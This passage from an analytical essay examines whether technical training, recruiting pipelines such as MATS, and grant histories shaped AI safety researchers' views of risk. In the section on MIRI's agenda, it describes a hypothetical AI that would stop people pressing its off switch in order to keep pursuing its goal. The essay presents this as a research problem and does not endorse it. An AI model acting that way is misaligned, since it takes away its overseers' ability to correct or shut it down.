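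In *Perceptions of Risk in the Management of Nuclear Wastes*, Jenkins-Smith, Espey and colleagues reported what appears to be the same survey alongside the views of non-scientists. In Colorado and New Mexico, 28% of the scientists thought that transporting nuclear waste posed "extreme risk" or "a lot of risk", compared with 65% of the general public and 71% of Sierra Club members. Scientific knowledge may not fully explain this gap, because only 37% of members of business associations and 27% of state legislators chose those answers, and most of them presumably knew little physics. Trust in the organisations that handle the waste may explain as much as training does.

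Political and social values are another possible cause. Rothman and Lichter (1987) suggested in *Elite Ideology and Risk Perception in Nuclear Energy Policy* that some elite groups worried about new technologies partly because they objected to American society more generally. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues found that political ideology helped predict legislators' views on nuclear waste but not scientists' views. The psychologist Paul Slovic concluded in *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* that scientists' values do influence their views of risk, particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise.

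Research on very low doses of radiation shows why those limits matter. Barke, Silva and Jenkins-Smith (2006) explain in *From Experts' Beliefs to Safety Standards* that scientists could not easily tell from the data whether doses below some threshold were harmless, whether cancer risk rose in proportion to the dose, or whether small doses did more harm than proportion would suggest. The choice between these models could change public spending by more than a trillion dollars, and the technical debate came to split between supporters and critics of nuclear programmes. There is even less data on AI catastrophes, which leaves more room for values and habits of thought to shape judgments of the risk.

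Disciplines disagree more sharply about climate change. Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 natural and social scientists about the economic effects of three scenarios: 3°C of warming by 2090, 6°C by 2175 and 6°C by 2090. Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reanalysed the answers of the 18 who completed the questions on economic damage. For 3°C of warming, two respondents expected a loss of less than 0.3% of world output and two expected more than 15%, at least fifty times as much. On average, the natural scientists expected far more damage than the "other social scientists", who were mostly mainstream economists. Environmental economists came in between. There were only a few natural scientists, so one very pessimistic respondent could have raised their average a good deal.

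Part of the disagreement may have been about what to count. Roughgarden and Schneider found that respondents who expected more damage tended to place a larger share of it outside the standard national accounts, which leave out things like the loss of species. When Nordhaus built his own model of climate and the economy, he started from an estimate that 3°C of warming would cost the United States 0.25% of its income. He raised this to 1% to allow for damage that was hard to quantify, and then to 1.33% for the whole world. Three quarters of the American figure was therefore his judgement of what the measurements had missed, and an ecologist might have chosen a very different allowance.

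The economist Steve Keen thinks his profession made worse mistakes than this. In *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change* (2020), he criticised economists for assuming that about 90% of economic output would be unaffected because it happens indoors. In *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021) contrasted scientists' warnings that much of the world would become less habitable with economists' predictions that 6°C of warming would reduce world output by only 7.9%. If Keen is right, the tools of economics distorted its estimates, although he learned the same tools and came to the opposite view.

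Many other economists are worried too. In a survey by the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), 738 economists with doctorates widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably justify the costs. Only 34% of those invited took part, and worried economists may have been more likely to reply. In an earlier survey by the same institute, 41% of economists who had published on climate change in leading journals thought it was already harming the world economy (Sustainable Brands, *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*). These specialists resemble Nordhaus's environmental economists, who were gloomier than their mainstream colleagues. The work people choose after their degree, or their reasons for choosing it, may affect how they judge a risk as much as the degree does.

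Maria Powell found a similar division in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of billionths of a metre. For *New Risk or Old Risk, High Risk or No Risk?* (2007), she interviewed scientists who developed nanotechnologies and scientists who studied how technologies affect health and the environment. The developers tended to think that nanotechnology posed no new risks, while the others tended to think it might. Her interviews are better evidence of how scientists reason than of how common each view is.

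But scientists are sometimes more worried than the public. In another study from 2007, which the University of Wisconsin–Madison described in *Nanotech's health, environment impacts worry scientists*, they were more concerned about how nanotechnology might affect health and the environment. More than 30% of the scientists worried about human health, compared with 20% of the public, according to TechNewsWorld. Few members of the public would have known enough about nanotechnology to fear it in particular, whereas nearly everybody had heard of nuclear waste.

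### Doable problems

Critch suspected that people disbelieve in problems they cannot yet see how to solve. Sociologists and economists have studied how feasibility affects what people work on, which is easier to observe than what they believe.

In *Constructing 'Do-able' Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), the sociologist Joan Fujimura argued that a problem becomes doable when three levels of work fit together: the experiment, the laboratory, and the wider world of funders, colleagues and institutions. A biologist with an excellent question and a workable experiment may still get nowhere if the laboratory lacks the equipment or nobody will fund the work. Scientists make problems doable partly by reshaping them to suit the people and resources available. By this account, alignment research could have become the field's main activity because its experiments, skills and funding came to fit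 together, without anyone deciding that takeover was more likely than a coup.

Hoelzemann, Manso, Nagaraj and Tranchero ran an experiment on a related question in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (2024). Participants searched among options of unknown value, and some received accurate information about one option. When that option was good but not the best, people tended to settle for it and explore less, and they could end up worse off than if they had received no information.

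A participant can settle for a decent option without believing it is the best, so she is more like Kaplan's drunkard, who looks for his key where the light is good, than his boy with the hammer, who finds that everything needs pounding. Neither study shows that people judge a danger differently when there is feasible work to do on it.

Doing the more feasible research might still change risk estimates indirectly. If alignment researchers run hundreds of experiments while hardly anyone studies coups, there will be much more evidence about misaligned AI than about coups. Readers may then mistake the amount of evidence for the size of the danger, which is the availability heuristic again. But if most of the experiments went well, they would make AI takeover look less likely.

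### Do economics courses make people selfish?

The surveys of scientists compare people who chose different careers, so they cannot show that the careers changed anyone's views. The biologists may already have distrusted nuclear power at 18. Economists have long argued about the same problem with their own students, who often behave more selfishly than others in experiments.

For *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players always gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. About 60% of economics students betrayed their partner, compared with about 39% of other students. Like the surveys of scientists, this comparison can't show by itself that training caused the difference, because selfish people may be drawn to economics.

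The three researchers therefore also questioned students at the beginning and end of a term, asking, for example, whether they would return a lost envelope of cash to its owner. Some were taking introductory economics with a game theorist, some with a specialist in economic development, and others were taking astronomy. Answers became less honest over the term more often in the game theorist's class than among the astronomy students. This is much better evidence of a training effect, because comparing students' answers with their own earlier ones allows for whatever made them choose economics, and the astronomy students show how much answers change over a term anyway. But the students had chosen their courses, and they were only predicting their own behaviour, so some may have learned to admit to selfishness they already had.

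In *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (2003), Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier studied real donations by students at the University of Zurich. Every term, students had to decide whether to give a few francs to two funds, one for students in financial difficulty and one for foreign students. New students first made this decision before attending any lectures, and those enrolled in economics already gave less than other students. Studying economics did not make them less generous. Frey and Meier concluded that the difference came from who chose to study economics.

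The two studies reached different conclusions, but they also measured different things. A course might change what students say about a lost envelope without changing whether they give a few francs to charity. Estimates of AI risk are more like the answers about the envelope, because both are statements people can revise without giving anything up. If anything, this makes it more plausible that training affects these estimates than the Zurich results alone would suggest.

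The same method would work for AI safety. Suppose that, on average, new technical researchers attribute 60% of the total risk to misaligned takeover and new policy researchers attribute 45%. Three years later, the same researchers' figures are 66% and 49%. Work in the field cannot have caused the 15-point gap on arrival, though a university degree might have. Both figures then rose, perhaps because of something in the news. If the news affected both groups equally, it accounts for 4 points of the technical researchers' 6-point rise. Only the remaining 2 points could come from the difference between the two groups' work.

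Researchers would also have to keep questioning people who left, since the average risk estimate among those who stay will rise if doubters tend to quit. A lottery would deal with the remaining differences between the groups. A training programme with more suitable applicants than places could choose among the borderline ones at random, then question the winners and losers a few years later. Any gap too large to be chance would be an effect of the programme, but some of it might come from sound arguments the winners had heard and the losers had not.

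### People close to a technology

In several of these cases, the people closest to a technology feared it least. Physicists and engineers worried less about nuclear waste than biologists did, and developers of nanotechnology worried less than scientists who studied its harms. If AI followed this pattern, technical training would make people less afraid of it, and a technically trained field would underestimate the danger from AI systems themselves, which is the opposite of what critics of AI safety claim.

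Alignment researchers, however, resemble both groups. They have much the same training as the engineers who build AI systems, but their job, like a toxicologist's, is to study potential harm. Barke and Jenkins-Smith found that field and employer were each associated with views of nuclear risk, so an alignment researcher's training and job might have opposite effects on how they judge AI risk. The comparison also suggests that a survey should distinguish technical researchers who work on safety from those who don't.

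The fault-tree experiment is the closest match to the claim about AI safety, even though it was about cars, because it measured how people divide a total risk among its causes. None of the surveys of scientists did. The effect may well be smaller for AI safety researchers, because the experiment's participants had only a diagram and a short questionnaire, whereas researchers have years to think, and critics such as Critch and Davidson keep pointing out missing causes. But students and mechanics made the same kind of error because they were looking at the same incomplete diagram. Technical and policy researchers in AI safety read many of the same papers and use many of the same lists of dangers. If those lists are the source of a blind spot, both groups will have it, and a survey comparing them will find no difference.

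## What were AI safety researchers trained in?

Most technical researchers in AI safety studied computer science, mathematics or a closely related subject, as the critics suppose. But almost half of the people in the field now do other kinds of work, and there is very little information about what they studied.

### How many people do technical work

The most detailed recent headcount, from September 2025, came to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical work such as policy, forecasting and campaigning. (One full-time equivalent is one person working full time, or two working half time.) The corresponding estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100, so technical work's share appears to have fallen from 75% to about 55% in three years.

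The true fall was probably smaller. About 290 of the 489 non-technical staff on the 2025 list work at organisations that already existed in 2022. If the earlier estimate of 100 was right, those organisations must have almost tripled their non-technical staff. It seems more likely that the earlier estimate missed many people.

The 2025 count has problems too. Its author looked for organisations with Google and an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated how many of their staff worked on safety. This method misses people who do safety research at organisations that don't call it that, including many universities, and the list has few Chinese groups. Someone at the Center for Human-Compatible AI thought it had about 18 technical researchers, not the 10 listed, and someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought only about a quarter of its 25 people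 worked on relevant topics. Apart Research is on the list twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

The 500 include people who are not policy researchers, such as 50 at the European AI Office and 20 at Pause AI, a campaign group. The technical total also includes people who run training programmes and shared offices. Technical staff probably still outnumber everyone else, but no longer by much.

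Trainees are more skewed toward technical research. As of spring 2026, an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships that year, compared with perhaps 500 in governance and policy. Many of these trainees will not find jobs in the field, since they outnumber its entire 2025 workforce.

### Degrees and jobs

MATS, a fellowship programme in Berkeley that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, is one of the main ways into technical work. Of the 63 fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme, 28% had a doctorate or were working towards one. Another 30% had a master's as their highest degree, and 38% had a bachelor's. When MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in 2024, 72 people (46%) replied. A fifth of them had a doctorate, and the rest were evenly split between bachelor's and master's degrees.

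These figures show the level of the degrees but not their subjects. MATS's advice to applicants is a better clue to the subjects. It said that the ideal candidate had done technical research at postgraduate level in a subject such as computer science, machine learning, mathematics or physics. Some mentors accepted engineering experience instead, and the programme encouraged people who fell short of the ideal to apply anyway. Even so, the description may well have deterred political scientists from applying.

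Established researchers have similar backgrounds. In one set of interviews about how people got into AI safety, every researcher had studied at least one subject in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, most often computer science or mathematics. Some may also have a second degree in a subject such as philosophy or economics. Three had dropped out of doctoral programmes, and almost all the others had finished one or were still enrolled. The interviewers warned that they had not chosen people at random.

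The blogger Tim Boucher quoted these interviews as a sign of what is wrong with the field. He thinks the viewpoints of mathematicians and computer scientists are not enough on their own for something that affects so many people's lives. He would like AI safety to learn from "trust and safety", the work of protecting users of online platforms, which depends more on communication, ethics and the humanities. People who do that work know a lot about how abusers get around rules, so their absence would matter most for judging the risk of misuse. They have no obvious advantage in judging whether an AI system might acquire unintended goals.

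People who work in AI policy may not have studied policy. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who said that candidates for governance jobs most lacked direct government experience, and that many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch or how officials make policy. Only a few of the interviews were about governance, but they suggest that many applicants for policy jobs have technical backgrounds. If employers hire them, technical training is more common in the field than the headcount implies, and a survey that compares technical researchers with policy researchers may be comparing people with similar degrees.

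### From student group to fellowship

A computer science student might join an AI safety group at university, read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* with its members and follow debates on LessWrong. 80,000 Hours might give her career advice. She could then take an introductory course, join a part-time research project and apply to full-time fellowships such as MATS, hoping to get a job afterwards. Philanthropic grants pay for much of this route.

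Scholars who studied the field's "epistemic culture", meaning its shared ways of producing and judging knowledge, argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. They looked at web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and concluded that the community's moral convictions had fused with its claims to knowledge. They did not measure whether anyone's estimates of AI risk changed. But their findings suggest why the effects of training are so hard to isolate, since students have learned machine learning and the field's usual list of dangers together by the time they reach a fellowship.

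In 2025 one critic complained that the route into the field leads almost entirely to research. The critic counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for people who did not want to become researchers, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet in a survey of 25 effective altruism leaders, leadership, policy expertise and media engagement ranked as the skills most worth recruiting. The critic argued that someone who narrowly misses a research fellowship might have been outstanding in government or advocacy, but leaves thinking that research was the only way in. John Wentworth partly blames the field's recruiting for the problems that alignment researchers choose to work on.

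By spring 2026 there were about 15 to 20 fellowships for governance and policy. This is consistent with the earlier count, because some of them train people to do policy research. The complaint is therefore only partly about technical skills. A political scientist who writes reports on treaties is a researcher too, and a programme that selected only people like her would still be short of managers and campaigners.

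### Why programmes choose as they do

Programmes have practical reasons for being selective. MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants in winter 2023–24 and said that mentors' time was its scarcest resource. Nearly all mentors (95%) said that taking on one more fellow would have slowed their own projects. MATS also expects a few exceptional people to account for most of its impact, so it would rather reject a strong candidate than admit a weak one.

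MATS picks the mentors first and lets them choose their own fellows, because it thinks mentors know best who could contribute to their projects. New recruits therefore tend to have the skills that existing researchers need. In the 2023–24 programme, 52% of the fellows' final presentations were about interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. MATS estimated that the field had roughly 500 technical researchers, and it worried that adding about 60 fellows while favouring one style of research might accidentally steer the whole field. It planned to reduce the dominance of interpretability and to support mentors in governance.

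*Talent needs of technical AI safety teams*, which drew on 31 interviews, reported that the leading AI companies had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced experimenters with machine learning backgrounds. Interviews that MATS held in late 2025 suggest a shortage of senior people who can supervise beginners. Organisations that cannot train anyone have to hire people who need little help, and they rely heavily on recommendations from trusted colleagues.

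Some people with experience of hiring have also defended the preference for technical candidates in other jobs. One said they could teach a researcher to manage people, but could not teach someone with a business degree enough about the technical work to set good priorities. A mathematician who had worked in the civil service agreed, and recalled teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation until every one of them dropped out. This argument is reasonable for jobs in which managers choose between experiments, but much weaker for jobs persuading legislators, where candidates tend to lack knowledge of government.

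These reasons apply whichever danger a programme's staff think is greatest. A programme with limited capacity for supervision and mostly technical supervisors will take mostly technical recruits, even if its staff think a coup is more likely than a takeover by misaligned AI.

Experienced people from other professions describe the hiring process as another obstacle. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports 25 interviews, 18 of them with professionals trying to enter the field. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. People who are struggling to get hired have a reason to blame the process, but some of the people hiring gave similar accounts. Five of them said that questions about candidates' values really tested how familiar candidates were with the community, such as whether they had attended certain events and knew the right vocabulary.

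Screening for worry about AI could affect the field's views of risk more directly than a preference for programmers does. In the earlier example of 1,000 graduates, recruiting by skill alone did not change the average estimate, but real programmes also select for worry. MATS looked for people who had technical experience and wanted to work in AI safety to reduce catastrophic risk. Its fellows are therefore likely to be more worried than other computer scientists before they do any research. Whether they also attribute a larger share of the total risk to takeover depends on which danger worried them first.

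### Intelligence and softer skills

Alignment researchers might have personality traits, values and opinions in common, as well as training. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) described these for about 125 of them. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop work at AE Studio, a company that does its own alignment research. They found nearly all their respondents through a post on LessWrong and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible one. The donations came to about $3,720, enough for 93 people, so some of the 125 may not have been eligible.

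Most respondents were under 30, 84% were men, and 18% said they were leading or helping to lead an alignment organisation. About 55% called themselves politically progressive to some extent, and only four people called themselves conservative. Respondents scored higher than the general population on neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions), openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. Berg and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to negative emotions may help draw people to AI safety. If so, it would probably make them worry more about every kind of catastrophe, which would raise their estimate of the total risk without changing how they divide it between different catastrophes.

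Survey respondents also named the single quality they thought makes someone most effective, and guessed what the rest of the community would say. They overestimated how many of their peers would choose high intelligence, and underestimated how much their peers valued a strong work ethic, the ability to collaborate and people skills.

The size of this gap is uncertain. Berg and colleagues write that respondents overestimated the value placed on intelligence by a factor of about 2.5. However, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which also covers about 250 effective altruists, reports that factor for them and describes the effect as less dramatic among alignment researchers. Its finding about softer skills is also about the effective altruists.

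Even a modest gap between what the field seems to value and what its members value could put people off. Someone good at negotiation might not apply to a field that seems to care only about brilliance, even though its members would have welcomed them. But intelligence is different from mathematical training, and plenty of lawyers are highly intelligent. More directly, over 55% of the alignment researchers agreed that their field should be more multidisciplinary, though they had expected their colleagues to be lukewarm about the idea. Men and women also differed on whether alignment research requires an engineering-style background. Nearly all respondents came from LessWrong, so the results may not represent researchers who don't read it very well.

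More recent data suggest that programmes have begun to consider soft skills, and that coding tests may be less useful than they look. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS programme and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of the applications. On the main experimental track, each applicant's score combined research skills, technical ability and soft skills.

The same analysis covers a programming test that MATS had used for several years. In three groups of applicants, someone who got in had a 70 to 78% chance of having outscored someone who didn't. Among those who got in, though, scores had almost no relationship with how highly mentors later rated their work. Part of the reason may be that most of them were already good programmers, so there was little difference for the test to detect. The result doesn't show that a fellow who could not program would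 have done just as well.

### Safety and ethics

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI is already causing, such as unfair decisions by automated systems. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often ethics and safety researchers write papers together. They used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on either subject in the proceedings of 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They called a paper "pure" safety or "pure" ethics if all its keywords came from that subject's list, and classified authors the same way, based on their papers.

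Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp, compared with the roughly 50% expected if pure safety and pure ethics authors had chosen each other at random. But 51% of the authors belonged to neither camp. Their papers had keywords from both the safety and ethics lists, which suggests they had worked on both subjects. The 83.1% is higher than the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), which is possible only if it leaves out collaborations involving these mixed authors.

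Roytburg and Miller also emphasise how few people connect AI safety and ethics. The best-connected 1% of authors appear on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the two camps. But the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the authors' safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence on a few people isn't due to the divide.

Most of the 12 conferences are about machine learning or language processing, and many of the ethics researchers presumably studied computer science too. Yet they worry about different dangers than safety researchers do, so a technical education evidently does not lead everyone to put misaligned takeover first. The colleagues people find afterwards may matter more. Roytburg and Miller left out most of the journals and reports where lawyers and political scientists publish, so their study does not show how isolated safety researchers are from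 those fields.

### Security staff and company employees

The largest gap in the figures is in AI security. The 2025 headcount has only five organisations in that category, with 21 staff in total, or about 3% of the technical total. It leaves out the people who guard model weights inside AI companies, and there may be many of them. In one recent analysis of 80,000 Hours' job board, nearly half of the vacancies at AI companies called for information security skills. Few AI safety programmes train people for this work, so most people who do it probably came from ordinary computer security. They would have much the same technical skills as a programmer, but would be used to thinking about thieves and spies.

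Safety staff at AI companies are hard to count. The same headcount lists 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, but has no entry for Anthropic's policy staff. The figures are so round that they look like guesses. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, also had to rely on a rough estimate, and thought that the companies' safety staff might all fit on one transatlantic flight. The count depends on who is included, since an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests may belong to a product team.

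Many of these engineers took a different route into safety work. MATS found that when AI companies need people to build safety research into their products, they mostly choose engineers they already employ. These engineers have the technical training that critics worry about, but many of them may never have joined a student group or had to show that they feared a catastrophe to get a fellowship. Comparing their risk allocations with those of MATS alumni would help separate the influence of a technical education from that of the recruiting route.

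## Which work did funders pay for?

Funders' early choices only partly fit the critics' account. In 2015, about 60% of the money in the field's first formal grant competition went to technical research. But in 2019, the field's main philanthropic funder gave more money to launch a policy think tank than it had given to its two best-known technical grantees combined.

### MIRI's mathematical problems

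According to Critch, the field's habit of imagining one AI system serving one person came from MIRI's technical agenda. MIRI announced this agenda in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (23 December 2014), though people usually date it to 2015. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described six research topics that they thought would make it easier to align AI systems much more intelligent than people.

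One topic was how an AI system should learn about a world that contains it. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner that sees a stream of ones and zeros and predicts what comes next. It considers every computer program that could be producing the stream, and gives more weight to simpler programs. Solomonoff's learner is outside the world it observes, but a real AI system runs on hardware that is part of the world, and nobody had worked out what the ideal learner would be in that case. A related problem was how to specify goals. If programmers tell a system to make diamonds, and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms, the system has to find the atoms in whatever model of physics it has learned, which could be hard if the model is a quantum one.

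Another topic was what makes a decision good. Suppose a program plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both betray. The copies must make the same choice, so the program will do better by cooperating. But standard causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed while the program considers its own, so betrayal always looks better. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that accounted for the connection between the copies.

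They also wanted a theory of uncertainty about logic. Someone might reasonably give each possible value of the billionth digit of pi a 10% chance. Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow this, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. The theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from what they know, but no real computer does.

The fourth topic was how an AI system could trust a more intelligent successor it had designed. The system can't predict everything the successor will do, or the successor would not be more intelligent. It might reason that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system powerful enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A system that relies on formal proof therefore can't prove the first premise, that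 its own reasoning is sound.

The remaining two topics were correcting an AI system's mistakes and teaching it what people value. As an example of the first, a system that expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running, and none if someone presses its off switch, would have a reason to stop people from pressing it. If its programmers offered it 12 units for being switched off, it would have a reason to press the switch itself. Soares and Fallenstein thought that existing proposals for making a system indifferent to being switched off solved only part of the problem. For the second, they imagined programmers showing a system many examples of happy people, labelled "good", and of suffering people, labelled "bad". The system might conclude that people value anything human-shaped that looks happy, and build cheerful mechanical dolls.

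These problems suit logicians and mathematicians, and Soares and Fallenstein said they chose them partly because progress looked possible. Four of the six topics concern building a system that reliably pursues any goal at all, because that challenge had produced the most questions they could work on at the time. They favored questions that were easier to study, but they also left out methods for proving that software works as intended, which they considered absolutely crucial, mainly because plenty of researchers were already studying them.

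Soares and Fallenstein also warned that total control over a superintelligent system could put "unprecedented power into the hands of a small few", a danger that critics say the field overlooks. They then largely set this aside as one of several philosophical questions. A political scientist would probably have called it a political question and asked what institutions could prevent such a concentration of power.

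A precise agenda also had practical advantages for MIRI, because a list of open problems gave mathematicians something to work on and donors something to fund. According to *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot*, MIRI was then trying to establish itself as a research institute after concentrating on building a movement.

### The 2015 grant competition

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce the dangers of powerful technologies, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico. Elon Musk then promised the institute $10 million for research, and it invited proposals. About 300 applicants asked for $105 million in total. The institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists the 37 winners and the amount recommended for each.

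The institute did not publish a breakdown by subject. Sorting the grants by their titles gives these shares:

| Subject | Grants | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research, except security | 24 | $3.93 million | 59% |
| AI security | 1 | $0.10 million | 1% |
| Policy, strategy, economics and ethics | 10 | $2.47 million | 37% |
| Training in reasoning skills | 2 | $0.20 million | 3% |
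| Total | 37 | $6.70 million | 100% |

Some grants could go in more than one row. Moving a $200,000 project on AI threats to the financial system from technical research to policy would change the technical share to 56% and the policy share to 40%. The total is also uncertain, because the same annual report gives $7.1 million and the Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million.

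The largest grant by far was $1.5 million to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) describes the project as an Oxford-Cambridge centre for studying policy relevant to AI. The competition had a separate category for new centres, which were to focus on policy and forecasting, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).

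Without Bostrom's centre, policy's share of the money falls to 19%. The other nine policy grants averaged about $108,000, compared with about $164,000 for the technical ones. A student interested in technical work could have approached any of about two dozen funded projects, many of them led by university computer scientists, while a politics student would have found one large centre and a few small projects. This difference may have affected recruitment more than you would expect from the overall shares.

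MIRI received $250,000 for its agenda, less than 4% of the total, and a Cambridge project on the problem of trusting a successor received another $36,750. The largest technical grant, $342,727, went to Stuart Russell at Berkeley for work on human values and moral reasoning in machines.

Many of the technical projects had little direct connection with AI systems taking over. One was about recognising when a neural network will be wrong, another about getting AI systems to explain their decisions, and a third about checking the software that controls physical machines. For one of the strategy projects, Seth Baum's team received $100,000 to estimate the chances of good and bad outcomes from superintelligence, partly by drawing fault trees, the kind of diagram that misled the students and mechanics in the car experiment.

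So a grant's subject doesn't reliably show which danger its funder had in mind. None of the 37 titles mentions a coup or the concentration of power, although a centre as broad as Bostrom's could have studied either. On this evidence, the critics can argue more convincingly that funders neglected a particular danger than that they neglected policy.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 to the 2015 competition and later became the field's main philanthropic funder. Its large early technical grants included about $5.6 million in 2016 to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley, and $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. The OpenAI grant is hard to classify because it also bought influence over the company, through a board seat for Karnofsky.

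Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* records a January 2019 grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET, a policy think tank. This was more than the two grants above combined. Open Philanthropy gave CSET another $8 million in January 2021, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* lists a further $38.9 million. The three grants total $101.9 million.

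CSET's founders had the skills that critics say the field lacks. Its director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. His colleagues included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology, a former chief judge of the US military appeals court and a former Pentagon official who had worked on arms control. Georgetown University described CSET as the country's largest centre of its kind in *Largest US Center on Artificial Intelligence and Policy Comes to Georgetown*.

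These grants contradict any claim that the early money went only to technical research, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that technical research had more money before 2019, when the field's habits were forming. Open Philanthropy made the CSET grant partly to reduce the risk of accidents by political means. It thought some of the most important risks were accidents and the effects of many actors responding to each other, as in an arms race, and it feared that officials who cared only about staying ahead technologically would make both much worse. The grant doesn't show that Open Philanthropy was worried about coups.

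Security work appears less often in the grant records, but some of its funders were outside effective altruism. In November 2019 the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant gave CSET $2 million over two years to study AI and cybersecurity. Much of that work was about how AI would change attacks and defences in general, a broader subject than protecting AI systems.

These well-known grants aren't enough to calculate shares of funding for each year, because they leave out hundreds of smaller ones. For recent years, the evidence is mainly impressions and the sizes of individual programmes. In 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them within five months. That is about two fifths of what it had committed to CSET for 2019 to 2025.

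Other funders have also been looking for technical proposals. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, lists recent calls from the British government's AI Security Institute, the Future of Life Institute, and a fund run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. He believes technical research is considerably better funded than policy, but says he did not seriously try to measure the difference. AI companies also spend heavily on technical safety research, and including their budgets would raise the technical share. But companies have commercial reasons to want reliable models, whichever catastrophe their staff fear most.

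### What funders wanted to buy

Few of the reasons funders have given for their choices depend on thinking that misaligned takeover is the most likely danger. One reason is that some research is easier to fund. In 2022 Karnofsky published a *detailed discussion of important, actionable questions for the most important century*, a list of problems he wanted people to work on. He asked which "well-scoped" research would be especially useful for alignment, meaning research that a capable newcomer could learn and contribute to without first adopting an unusual view of the world.

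Karnofsky divided existing alignment research into three kinds. The first fitted well into academic and engineering traditions but was not necessarily aimed at the hardest parts of the problem. The second came from deep worry about catastrophe but was practically incomprehensible to outsiders. He wanted the third kind, which addressed the hardest parts and was open to outsiders. He thought only a vanishingly small share of current work qualified, although he was glad that a larger share existed and would have funded it. He wrote that if someone could identify more research of the third kind, funders could support it with fellowships, conferences and prizes, and AI companies would want to hire people to do it.

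Anyone who spends a lot of money is likely to prefer work that is easy to describe and judge. A funder can announce a competition for experiments on deceptive AI systems and get hundreds of comparable proposals. A competition for preventing coups would be harder to run, because a good proposal might consist of a few private conversations with generals. This preference could tilt spending towards technical work even if every grantmaker considered power concentration the top priority. Karnofsky, though, complained that much of the academically respectable work missed the point, so he did not simply want whatever was easy to fund.

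His list also has a long section on strategy. He asked, for example, how an AI company or a government should behave when it is close to building AI that could transform the world. He worried that helping the "right hands" to get there first could speed up AI development, and that persuading careful developers to slow down could help the wrong hands. He wasn't yet paying for a large campaign because, without good arguments that alignment would be very hard, he did not know what message to spread. If there were such arguments, he thought "a huge amount of talent and money" could go to persuasion alone.

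Open Philanthropy had earlier worried that political attention would do harm. In 2015 it saw some risk that any work on AI safety would lead to counterproductive regulation, although it expected its grant to reduce that risk on balance. In 2019 it still thought heavy government involvement might be premature, and was reassured that CSET's staff shared its caution. A funder with these worries would pay for policy analysis long before lobbying. This fits the recollection of McLean's interviewees that the field had underestimated legislation, but Open Philanthropy's reason was the worry about harm rather than a belief that technical people could solve everything themselves.

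Dickens thinks this caution is no longer useful. He argues that policy research reduces risk only if somebody persuades governments and companies to adopt the results, and that hardly anyone is paid to do this. By a quick estimate, advocacy receives less than a tenth as much money as research. He also cites an estimate, based on LinkedIn profiles, that there are three governance researchers for every governance advocate. Part of his argument is that a decade or two of careful policy research would be ideal if advanced AI were far away, but that it probably isn't. Dickens says that he has no background in policy, and that some people he respects believe advocacy backfires by default.

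If Dickens is right, critics who compare technical research with policy research are making the wrong comparison. Funders may favour both kinds of research over drafting bills and talking to legislators. That preference would suit academics in general, including philosophers and economists, and would have little to do with mathematical training.

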